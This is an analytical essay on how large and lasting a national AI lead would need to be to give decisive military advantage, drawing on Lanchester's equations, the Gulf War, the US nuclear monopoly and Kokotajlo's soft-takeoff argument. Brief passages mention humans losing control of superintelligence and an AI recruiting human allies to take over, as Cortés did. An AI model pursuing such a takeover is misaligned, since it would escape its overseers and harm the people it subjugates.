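# How Large and How Lasting an AI Lead Would Have to Be to Give Decisive Military Advantage

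## What counts as a lead, and what counts as a decisive military advantage?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can write and attack software, sift intelligence reports, help with scientific research and guide weapons. A state that gets well ahead of its rivals in AI might therefore gain military superiority that they cannot counter. Most writing on this possibility concerns the United States and China, usually with the United States ahead, but the reasoning applies to whichever side leads. This writing often uses the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches competent humans at all kinds of mental work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them.

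Opinions differ enormously on how large a lead is required. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance and that even a lead of months might be enough. The international-relations scholar James Fearon thinks that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

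Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, find the same split across expert opinion generally. Their "dominance doctrine" predicts that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise its opponents' defences cheaply. Their "replacement doctrine" predicts that AI will take over much human work and speed up science, but will not produce a military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. (The remaining camp expects humans to lose control of superintelligence, in which case no state gets the advantage.)

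The disagreement is partly about facts nobody knows yet, such as how fast AI can improve itself, and partly a result of measuring different things. Aschenbrenner measures the lead in months and years. Fearon assumes the leader has a huge superiority, however long it took to build, and asks what the leader could safely do with it.

### World domination and military advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines it, as quoted by Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, as "a level of technological and other advantages" that is "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The level required depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not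 be enough today, and that dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them.

Later papers have narrowed the definition in different ways. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds permanence. The holder must be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (Pimpale) requires that the holder be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, which is easier to check.

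A decisive military advantage is narrower than a lead. It is superiority great enough to defeat or disarm a peer state with losses the leading state would accept, including those from nuclear retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the phrase for what superintelligence might give its first developer, and sets two conditions. Military capability must leap ahead very rapidly, because if it improves gradually, other states can run their own projects and stay roughly level. It must also undermine existing deterrents, above all the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

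A state could meet the narrower standard and still fall well short of Bostrom's. Mateusz argues that being "much more powerful" is not enough to subjugate a weaker country, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. These cases seem to bear more on domination than on military advantage. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad within weeks but could not get the political order they wanted afterwards. None of the opponents in these wars had nuclear weapons, so the cases offer little evidence about the losses a state would suffer in disarming one that did.

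### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. The usual historical example is the early American lead in nuclear weapons. According to Pimpale, only the United States had both practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, and some senior officers argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. The idea went no further than a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

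Whether the United States had a decisive advantage to forgo is less clear. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it rapidly built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. If the second participant is right, the episode is weak evidence about restraint, because the alternative was a long and terrible war.

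Pimpale would include willingness in the definition, because a weapon its owner would never use can hardly count as decisive. A germ that killed 99% of humanity might serve a terrorist group, but no democracy would release it. Patell and Guest separate ability from willingness. They call using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival "trampling", and they ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't do this. This is hard partly because intentions change: new people take office, and the same people may want more once they can have it. That is a good reason to estimate ability separately from intent, although the two can't be fully separated, because "a cost the leader would accept" depends on who is leading.

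### Three measures of a lead

A lead is most often measured in time, as the number of months or years the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. It can also be measured as a capability gap, which is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at one moment, regardless of the time separating them. A third measure is quantity, meaning how many chips, drones, missiles or other fielded systems each side has.

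The same lead in time can mean very different leads in capability, depending on how fast AI improves. One possible measure of capability is effective compute, the computing power used to develop AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Suppose two states each own a million AI chips and buy no more, so that all their progress comes from better software, and the follower makes the same progress as the leader exactly six months later. If effective compute doubles every *T* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader has 2^(*L*/*T*) times as much. With a doubling every twelve months, that is 2^(6/12), or about 1.4 times.

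Now suppose the leader's progress speeds up to a doubling every three months. Over the next half-year the leader's effective compute quadruples, while the follower's, still on the slow part of the path, grows by a factor of only 1.4. Then the follower speeds up too, and the ratio between them settles at 2^(6/3), or 4.

| Measure | When the leader speeds up | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Clock-time lead | 6 months | 6 months |
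| Capability gap (effective compute) | 1.4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Quantity of chips | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Measuring the lead only in calendar time would show no change, and counting chips would show no lead. The arithmetic does not help determine whether a fourfold gap in effective compute would matter in a war.

The quantity of weapons and chips deserves more attention than it usually gets. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a view on which military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. On that view, a brilliant model adds little in the short term without factories to build those weapons. Chips matter in a similar way, because they limit how many copies of a model a state can run. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) leave open whether a nation with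 ten times its adversary's AI computing could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They propose tracking "National Inference Compute", the sustained rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. They would also track how long a government needs to redirect computing to national purposes in an emergency, since chips scattered across private firms may be of little use then.

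### What widens a lead and what closes it

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of AI researchers, so better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. When this acceleration comes from AI improving AI software, with the stock of chips held fixed, it is called a software intelligence explosion. Human researchers are scarce and slow to train, but a developer can run many copies of a capable model at once. Amadori and colleagues describe the dominance doctrine's argument that once AI does most or all of the research, the supply of human experts no longer limits progress. If chips or energy become the limit, AI may help relieve that too, for instance by designing faster chips. The doctrine concludes that any gap between the leader and the rest could only grow. That conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. In the example above, the gap widened while only the leader was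 moving fast, and stopped widening when the follower reached the same stage. For the gap to keep growing, progress has to keep accelerating, or something has to prevent the follower from automating its own research.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology from leader to followers by trade, publication, imitation or theft, narrows a lead. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes a common view that growth will be continuous and shared among many projects, that other AI systems will always be only slightly less powerful than the best, and that coalitions will form against the front-runner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention two shortcuts for followers, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They add that when extra computing power and data bring diminishing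 returns, catching up to the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. A competitor that stays close behind by reproducing what the leader has shown to be possible is called a fast follower, and it can remain second for years.

### Why a second-strike force raises the bar

An attacker can miss many of its targets and still win a conventional war, but it has no such margin for error against an opponent with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe three ways to defeat such a force. The attacker can destroy every weapon in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences strong enough that retaliation is no longer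 a credible threat. Other kinds of superiority do not substitute for these. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior, yet there are firm limits on what the United States can impose on Russia on issues Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war.

A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one escapes, victory may be meaningless. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, even a first strike that was 95% effective would leave Russia or China able to do vast damage to the United States. An attacker with a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines would find all ten only about 60% of the time, if the chances were independent. Fearon adds that nobody can test a first strike under real conditions,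 and that the defender can use decoys, move weapons at random and cut systems off from networks.

These are strong reasons to expect that a decisive advantage would require a large lead, but they do not rule one out. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find submarines with better sensors, sabotage nuclear forces with tiny drones and mass-produce missile interceptors. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes a less exotic route, in which AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then quickly build the means for a disarming strike, while countries with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures in time. Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff in AI capabilities "could really change the calculus". Much of the dispute over nuclear deterrence is therefore about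 how quickly the leader could gain these capabilities and whether the defender would have time to respond.

### The four quantities that decide the matter

The leader gains a decisive military advantage only if its lead becomes large enough and stays that way until the leader has used it. The answer therefore depends on four quantities.

1. The size of gap needed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive. If one numbers successive levels of capability, they suggest, the leader might need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. The effect of a gap could also be abrupt. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning: a side that looks more moves ahead can set traps, but a trap works only if it lies deeper than the opponent can see, so a gap might bring little until it passes that depth and a great deal afterwards.

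2. The rate at which a gap grows. This depends largely on how much automated AI research speeds up progress, and for how long the leader has it alone. Paul Christiano, commenting in Grace's reading group, accepted that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

3. The time needed to exploit it. Conversion time runs from having a capable AI model to having fielded forces or usable operations that depend on it. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. Aschenbrenner thinks that the first superintelligences might be enough before any broad deployment, for example by hacking an enemy's forces into paralysis.

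4. The rate at which it erodes, through diffusion and through the rival's own progress. The follower has a conversion time too. If both sides take three years to turn a model into forces, a two-year lead in models becomes a two-year lead in forces, beginning three years late. It will be shorter if the follower can copy the finished weapons, or can use its slightly weaker AI to find a defence against them.

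## How large a gap in military technology has been decisive before?

No state with a large lead in AI has yet fought a peer, so estimates of the lead required rely on evidence from older weapons. Defence analysts have equations for how much better a force's weapons must be to make up for smaller numbers. Evidence also comes from wars and arms races in which one side had clearly better technology, though in most of them that side had other advantages too.

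### Trading quality against numbers

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester and a Russian, M. Osipov, independently worked out the standard equations during the First World War. The equations describe each side by how many units it has and how effective each unit is, meaning how fast it puts enemy units out of action. The sizes of the two forces are *B* and *R*, and their effectiveness per unit is *b* and *r*.

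When both sides use aimed fire, every unit can pick out a target and shoot at it, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

d*B*/d*t* = −*rR*  and  d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*

Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives a quantity, *bB*² − *rR*², that stays constant throughout the fight. The sides are evenly matched when it is zero. Under this result, known as Lanchester's square law, a force one-third the size of its enemy needs nine (3²) times the effectiveness per unit to match it. The factor is squared because the smaller force fires a third as many shots and each of its members draws three times as much fire.

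The linear law covers hand-to-hand fighting, where a soldier can face only one opponent at a time, and unaimed fire into an area, where a larger force offers more targets. Losses then depend on the product of the two forces' sizes, and *bB* − *rR* stays constant. A force one-third the size of its enemy needs only three times the effectiveness to match it. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that a modest increase in numbers easily makes up for poor fighting ability under the square law, but not under the linear one.

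Matching an enemy is not the same as beating it. As *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out, at exactly the matching ratio the two forces wear each other down to nothing, so the smaller side needs more than that to win. To win cheaply it needs far more. Suppose 100 units fight 300 until one side has none left:

| Effectiveness per unit, smaller force relative to larger | Outcome under the square law | Outcome under the linear law |
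|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger force wins with 283 left | Larger force wins with 200 left |
| 3 | Larger force wins with 245 left | Draw |
| 9 | Draw | Smaller force wins with 67 left |
| 16 | Smaller force wins with 66 left | Smaller force wins with 81 left |
| 100 | Smaller force wins with 95 left | Smaller force wins with 97 left |

Under the square law, the smaller force needs roughly a hundredfold superiority per unit to win with losses of 5%. A military advantage is decisive only if the leader can win with losses it would accept, so the superiority required is closer to hundredfold than ninefold.

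These numbers are only as reliable as the equations, which describe two isolated forces without reinforcements. Analysts have applied the equations to Iwo Jima, Kursk, the Ardennes and the war in Ukraine. According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), the results for particular battles have been unsatisfactory because chance plays such a large part in combat. Some analysts use an exponent of 1.5, between those of the two laws, which means the force one-third the size would need to be about 5.2 times as effective.

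"Effectiveness per unit" also combines everything about a weapon and its crew into one measure. In mock air battles over Nevada in the 1970s, the US Air Force and Navy flew their new and expensive F-15s and F-14s against cheaper, less advanced F-5s. The F-5s carried missiles that could home in on a target from any direction, which let them score simulated kills against the better aircraft. A follower may not need to match the leader's whole system if it can match the component that destroys the target. The Air Force afterwards chose to buy a mixture of F-15s and cheaper F-16s.

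### Missile combat

Lanchester's equations treat gunfire as a steady stream that nobody can intercept. Missiles arrive in a few large bursts, and defenders can shoot them down. In 1995 Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a set of equations for this kind of fighting. If *A* attacking ships each fire *α* accurate missiles, *B* defending ships each shoot down *z* of them, and a ship can take *x* hits before it is out of action, then one salvo costs the defender

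(*αA* − *zB*) / *x*

ships. The answer cannot be less than zero or more than the whole fleet.

Subtracting the missiles each fleet stops makes outcomes change much more abruptly. If two fleets of ten ships fight, and each ship fires four missiles, stops three and sinks on its second hit, then each fleet fires 40 missiles, stops 30 and loses five ships. If one side improves so that each of its ships fires five missiles and stops four, it stops all 40 incoming missiles and loses nothing, while 20 of its own get through and sink the entire enemy fleet. Under the square law, the better fleet would still lose more than a third of its ships after a comparable improvement.

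Numbers can reverse the result just as abruptly. If the weaker side has 15 ships instead of ten, it fires 60 missiles and 20 get past the better fleet's defences. The better fleet loses all ten of its ships, and the weaker side loses two or three. So a modest lead in quality could be decisive in missile combat, but only while the other side lacks the numbers to saturate the defence.

### The Gulf War as a test of technology

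In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his main evidence for the effect of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its soldiers had had plenty of time to dig in, so an attacker would normally have needed three or five times as many troops. The American-led coalition nevertheless won the ground war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner puts coalition losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraqi losses at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked in darkness and dust, none of which was exotic.

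If equal numbers of tanks had fought under the square law, the coalition's loss of 31 tanks against Iraq's 3,000 would imply that a coalition tank was nearly fifty times as effective as an Iraqi one. Aircraft destroyed many of the Iraqi tanks before the ground war started, but halving Iraq's losses still leaves a ratio of about 24, which is a lot to attribute to better guns and sights.

*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) offers a different explanation. Stephen Biddle, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, accepts that the result was extraordinary. By his count the coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, a rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. Every published forecast of coalition casualties was too high, the best by a factor of three and most by more than ten. Analysts knew roughly what weapons both sides had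 but could not predict how much the gap between them would matter.

Biddle also writes that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole, whereas Aschenbrenner has it barely matching them or falling short. One official estimate puts the Iraqi force at only 200,000 to 220,000 by the time of the ground invasion. But numbers don't explain the result either, because the coalition did just as well in battles where it didn't outnumber the Iraqis locally.

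Biddle argues against a purely technological explanation because the coalition's losses varied little even though its equipment varied widely. The US Marines fought mainly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights or the newest armour, yet lost fewer of them than the Army lost of its modern M1A1s. In exercises at the Army's National Training Center, M1A1 units almost always lost to a highly practised opposing force with simulated Soviet T-72s, the best tank Iraq had.

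Poor Iraqi skill can't fully explain the coalition's low losses either. Israel in 1967, Britain against the Italians in North Africa in 1941, and the Royal Marines against Argentine conscripts in 1982 all had large advantages in skill and motivation, but their loss rates were at least ten times the coalition's. Biddle concludes that technology and poor Iraqi skill multiplied each other's effects, because the Iraqis made a great many mistakes and modern weapons made those mistakes far more damaging.

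### Rerunning the battle of 73 Easting

Biddle tested this idea on the Battle of 73 Easting, fought in the Iraqi desert on 26 February 1991. Three company-sized troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment drove through a sandstorm into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. The Americans destroyed 113 armored vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. Investigators later surveyed the battlefield, interviewed participants and reconstructed each vehicle's movements minute by minute. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses used these data to recreate the battle in Janus, an Army combat simulation.

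Biddle could then change one thing at a time. On the Iraqi side, he varied two mistakes. The Republican Guard had put its tanks behind heaps of loose sand instead of digging them into the ground, which revealed their positions without protecting them. Its forward outposts had failed to warn the main force, so many crews were out of their vehicles when the shooting started. On the American side, he varied two technologies, thermal sights and control of the air, and one element of skill, whether the attackers arrived in a tight formation or strung out.

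| Run | Iraqi mistakes | American technology | American formation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical case | Both | Full | Tight | 2 |
| A | Neither | Full | Tight | Almost 50 |
| B | No warning | Full | Tight | 5 |
| C | Poor positions | Full | Tight | About 2 |
| D | Poor positions | No thermal sights | Tight | 39 |
| E | Both | No thermal sights | Tight | 16 |
| F | Both | No thermal sights or air control | Tight | 40 |
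| G | Both | Full | Strung out | More than 25 |

In run A the American attackers kept all their technology and lost more than 70% of their vehicles, while Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. A properly dug-in tank sits entirely below ground, with only its commander looking out, and moves up to fire once he sees a target. In a sandstorm he would see nothing until the Americans were close. Thermal sights gave the Americans a range advantage of more than 1,600 metres, but they had no exposed targets at that distance.

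Technology also mattered a great deal. When the defenders made the same two mistakes, taking away the Americans' thermal sights and air control raised American losses from 2 to 40. When the Americans had all their equipment, defenders who made only one of the mistakes did hardly better than those who made both. Defenders therefore had to make fewer mistakes against a more advanced attacker.

Run A bears most directly on the case of two capable states with unequal technology. Janus simulates crews performing to American standards unless someone programs in errors, so removing the two mistakes in effect gave the Iraqi equipment to American-quality crews. But the run was a harsh test of the attackers' technology, because they were also outnumbered and advancing on prepared positions. The runs cover a single afternoon of fighting in open desert, and Biddle removed only two technical advantages,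 leaving the M1A1's gun, ammunition and armour as they were.

### Whether technology alone would have been enough

The debate continued after Biddle's article. According to an account published by the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, those who put technology first and those who put human quality first both took the war as proof that they were right. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991) had taken a middle position within days of the ceasefire, attributing overwhelming victories to superior technology combined with inventive doctrine and strategy.

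The political scientist Daryl Press argued that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough to produce the outcome of the 1991 Gulf War. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi counterattack without loss, which suggested that skill was enough. The fighting at Wadi al Batin suggested the same of technology, because Iraqi tanks fired from close range and, on Press's account, could not penetrate the M1A1's armour.

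Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, rejects both examples. At Burqan the Iraqis were attacking, and defenders have often repelled attacks with few losses, whereas most of the coalition's ground combat involved assaulting prepared positions. At Wadi al Batin at least 76 T-72s scored between four and 11 hits from point-blank range, so the battle was a poor test of skilled defence. The T-72s also did knock out four M1A1s.

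Biddle's main complaint is that Press answers an easier question. Biddle wants to explain an unprecedentedly low loss rate, while Press wants to explain a lopsided win, and classes Israel's 1967 victory with that of 1991. But Press's question seems better for judging whether a military advantage is decisive, because a leader only needs to keep its losses acceptable, even if they aren't the lowest in history. Israel's losses in 1967 would have met that standard. Biddle grants that a skill imbalance alone produced Israel's one-sided win, so skill can be decisive with a much smaller technological gap than that of 1991.

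Biddle hypothesizes more broadly that advanced weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change little between equally skilled ones. If that holds for AI, a lead would help most against unskilled militaries and least against a competent peer. Biddle allows that future weapons might work differently. For example, AI might supply some of the skill itself by planning operations or catching a commander's mistakes, and it could do this for either side.

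### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union in August 1949. For those four years the United States was the only country with the bomb and had the world's largest economy, but it didn't dominate the world. Bostrom writes that it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible and then threatened, or carried out, strikes on the industry behind any rival's nuclear programme.

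The United States had very few atomic bombs at first. Declassified figures put the stockpile at about nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. It reached roughly 300 only in 1950, after the US monopoly had ended. There were also no long-range missiles, so bombers would have had to fly deep into Soviet territory. A participant in Katja Grace's reading group doubted that they could get through the strong Soviet air defences, and guessed that an attack would have led Stalin's army to overrun the rest of Europe.

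The United States invented the bomb four years before the Soviet Union, but its lead in being able to win a war with it was therefore much shorter. Pimpale dates real American superiority from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, so it began at about the time the monopoly ended. A state's military advantage may be largest some years after its rival has made the same breakthrough, if the state has been faster at building weapons in quantity.

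The US government was also unwilling to use its advantage, although Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated threatening or launching a first strike. Instead, it proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, under which the United States would have given up its monopoly and a United Nations agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. No great power could have vetoed penalties for cheating. Stalin expected other countries to outvote the Soviet Union, so he refused. He evidently didn't fear the American monopoly enough to accept terms he disliked.

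A state's will to use a military lead depends partly on the size of the lead. Bostrom argues that conquest by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable harm even during the American nuclear monopoly, but that a state able to disarm everyone else easily, without killing anybody, would be far more tempted. Another member of Grace's group said the United States would probably have declined a gamble with a 50% chance of world hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction. American restraint in the 1940s is thus partly evidence that the lead was too small.

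### How long the first state has stayed ahead

A table in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* gives Bostrom's estimates of how many months passed before a second state had each of six Cold War technologies, including the bomb. He chose them because the superpowers thought them important, for military reasons or for prestige.

| Technology | First state | Second state | Approximate lag | Third state |
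|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | United Kingdom, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months | United Kingdom, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | United Kingdom, 1968 |
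| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | United Kingdom, 1979 |

The dates depend on what counts as having the technology. The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb fits the first Soviet two-stage bomb, of November 1955, rather than the Soviet date of 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a cruder design. The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile in 1957, so a table of test flights would reverse the order for that weapon.

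With those reservations, the lags range from one month to five years, and half are four months or less. None gave the first state a decisive advantage over the second. Bostrom used the table to consider whether two AI projects would be likely to go through a rapid takeoff at the same time, and he concluded from it only that lags of a few months to a few years are typical.

These six races may be a poor guide to how long other leads would last. All six were between the same two rivals, both of which spent enormous sums to avoid falling behind, and the laggard often had help from spies and published research. States with fewer resources took much longer. China, for example, put a person in orbit 42 years after the Soviet Union did. Earlier monopolies could last even longer. By Bostrom's account, China kept how to make silk a secret for more than two thousand years. Some present-day leads may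 also outlast those of the Cold War, if the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli are right that complex modern weapons are harder to copy.

### Thirty years ahead of the whole world

In the AI Impacts essay on soft takeoff, Daniel Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if one state had pulled much further ahead than any of these. He imagines contests between countries from different years and compares their strength using chess's Elo rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in 11. He suggests that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910.

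He claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state had at least that margin over the whole world of 30 years before. He infers that a state with a 30-year lead over everyone else could have conquered them all. At sea, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete about a decade later. By obsolete he means that one new ship could beat all the old ones together. In the air, only ammunition would limit how many aircraft 30 years older a fighter could shoot down. On land, he points to colonialism and argues that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way.

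Kokotajlo describes this as an argument by analogy and adds that he is not a historian. The naval and air examples are persuasive for combat at sea and in the air, and may even suggest that a fleet would need less than a 30-year lead. But ships and aircraft have little cover, and Biddle's dug-in tanks show how much terrain can help a defender with older equipment. Ammunition also limits the advantage more than it might seem. Even a fighter that shoots down every opponent until its missiles run out has a fixed number of kills per flight, so a large enough enemy air force will have aircraft left.

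Numbers would also be a problem in Germany's imagined war on the world of 1910. An army outnumbered twenty to one would need units 400 times as effective as the enemy's to draw level under the square law, or 20 times as effective under the linear law. Modern tanks and aircraft might be 20 times as effective as horses and rifles, but 400 times seems unlikely. Even if Germany won, it would have to garrison the rest of the world.

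Colonial conquest is a complicated precedent because the conquerors rarely fought alone. Members of Grace's group argued about Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Critics pointed out that European diseases killed much of the population, the Spaniards took rulers hostage, and many local rebels joined them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too. That is a fair point about what a clever minority can achieve, but because the Spaniards had so much help, we can't tell from their victories how much their steel, guns and horses contributed.

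Thirty years of ordinary progress in military technology, from 1965 to 1995, did not clearly produce a decisive advantage against a nuclear power, which is the case that matters most. The United States of 1995 had stealth bombers, laser-guided bombs and the Global Positioning System, none of which was in service in 1965. But it had no defence that could have stopped the nuclear missiles the Soviet Union had in 1965, so a first strike would have had to destroy nearly all of them.

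### Decades, years and single weapons

In conventional war, a technology gap of decades looks decisive, but a gap of a few years seldom does. It's hard to be more exact because states that are decades apart in technology usually differ in wealth, training and organisation as well, so history offers almost no clean test of technology by itself. Biddle's run A is about as close as anyone has come to such a test, and it is a simulation.

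Most of the short leads were in a single weapon, which limits them as evidence in a different way. A state that lags in one field can often compensate in another, as the Soviet Union did when it countered the American bomb with a very large army in Europe. Aschenbrenner thinks a country could fall behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, and still keep the military balance, but he expects superintelligence to be different because it would speed up research on every kind of weapon at once. No state has had a lead of only a few years over a peer in nearly everything, so the failure of short leads in the past is weaker evidence against him than it first appears.

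## If technology moves faster, is a shorter lead enough?

States have won easily with technology decades better than their enemy's, but nobody is decades ahead in AI. A lead of a few years might be enough if AI speeds up research so much that a state can fit decades of ordinary progress into that time. Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in a 2019 AI Impacts essay, but later retracted a central part of it after realising that some kinds of lead get shorter when progress speeds up.

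### From thirty years to a few months

People who doubted that any AI project could pull far ahead often cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected the future to be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo accepted that forecast and argued from it as follows:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a state 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.
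2. If progress runs ten times as fast, three years bring as much change as 30 did. If it runs 100 times as fast, 0.3 years do, which is less than four months. So a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years should be enough.
3. Leads of that size are common between technology projects.
4. A leading project could keep such a lead for the few years that the transition lasts.

He put the chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world at 30% or more.

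An obvious objection is that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model, in which each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. A project can use its own secret ideas and everyone's public ones. Suppose there are 10,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and no rival has more than 80. The leader can then use 10,100 ideas and its closest rival 10,080, even if all the rivals together have thousands of secrets. The leader only has to hoard more than any single rival. If projects with more ideas also discover new ones faster, its hoard will grow faster than theirs. (In this example it would be only 0.2% faster, because nearly all the ideas are public.)

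Kokotajlo imagined the leading AI companies "going quiet" early in the transition. In his scenario, one of them starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but that comparison requires progress to be 30 to 300 times as fast. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years, and it reaches the 30-year mark only at 60 times or more.

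### Ideas and clock time

Kokotajlo withdrew step 4 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which he wrote around January 2021. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, and a soft takeoff is the fast but continuous growth that Christiano expected.) He had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in clock time. The leader's hoard may well grow, but its rivals are speeding up too, so they may need less time to match it:

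clock-time lead = ideas the rival is behind ÷ ideas the rival gains per year

If a rival is 100 ideas behind and finds 100 a year, the leader is one year ahead. If everyone then finds ideas ten times as fast, the same 100 ideas give the leader only a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need to be 1,000 ideas ahead.

Whether the leader can build that hoard depends on how much of its progress comes from its own research. Suppose every project keeps all its ideas secret. Kokotajlo compares two such projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the car behind still passes each point three seconds after the one in front. The leading project likewise keeps its clock-time lead while its lead in ideas multiplies, as the 2019 argument required.

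Suppose the leader produces only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research. Kokotajlo likens this to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The table shows where a leader that starts 100 ideas ahead stands one year after a tenfold speed-up. In the public case, both sides gain 900 public ideas that year, while the leader produces 100 secret ones and the rival produces 90.

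| Situation | Lead in ideas | Rival's gain per year | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 100 | 100 | 1 year |
| After it, all ideas secret | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 year |
| After it, 90% of progress public | 110 | 990 | About 6 weeks |

The correction removes much of the benefit that the leader seemed to get from acceleration. A 30-year lead at 100 ideas a year is 3,000 ideas, and so is the three-year lead that replaces it at 1,000 ideas a year. A leader with 100 secret ideas is 2,900 short in either case. Faster progress lets it make up the difference sooner, but only with ideas that it finds itself and keeps from its rivals. Kokotajlo concludes that, for a project that produces a small share of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout the transition is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century.

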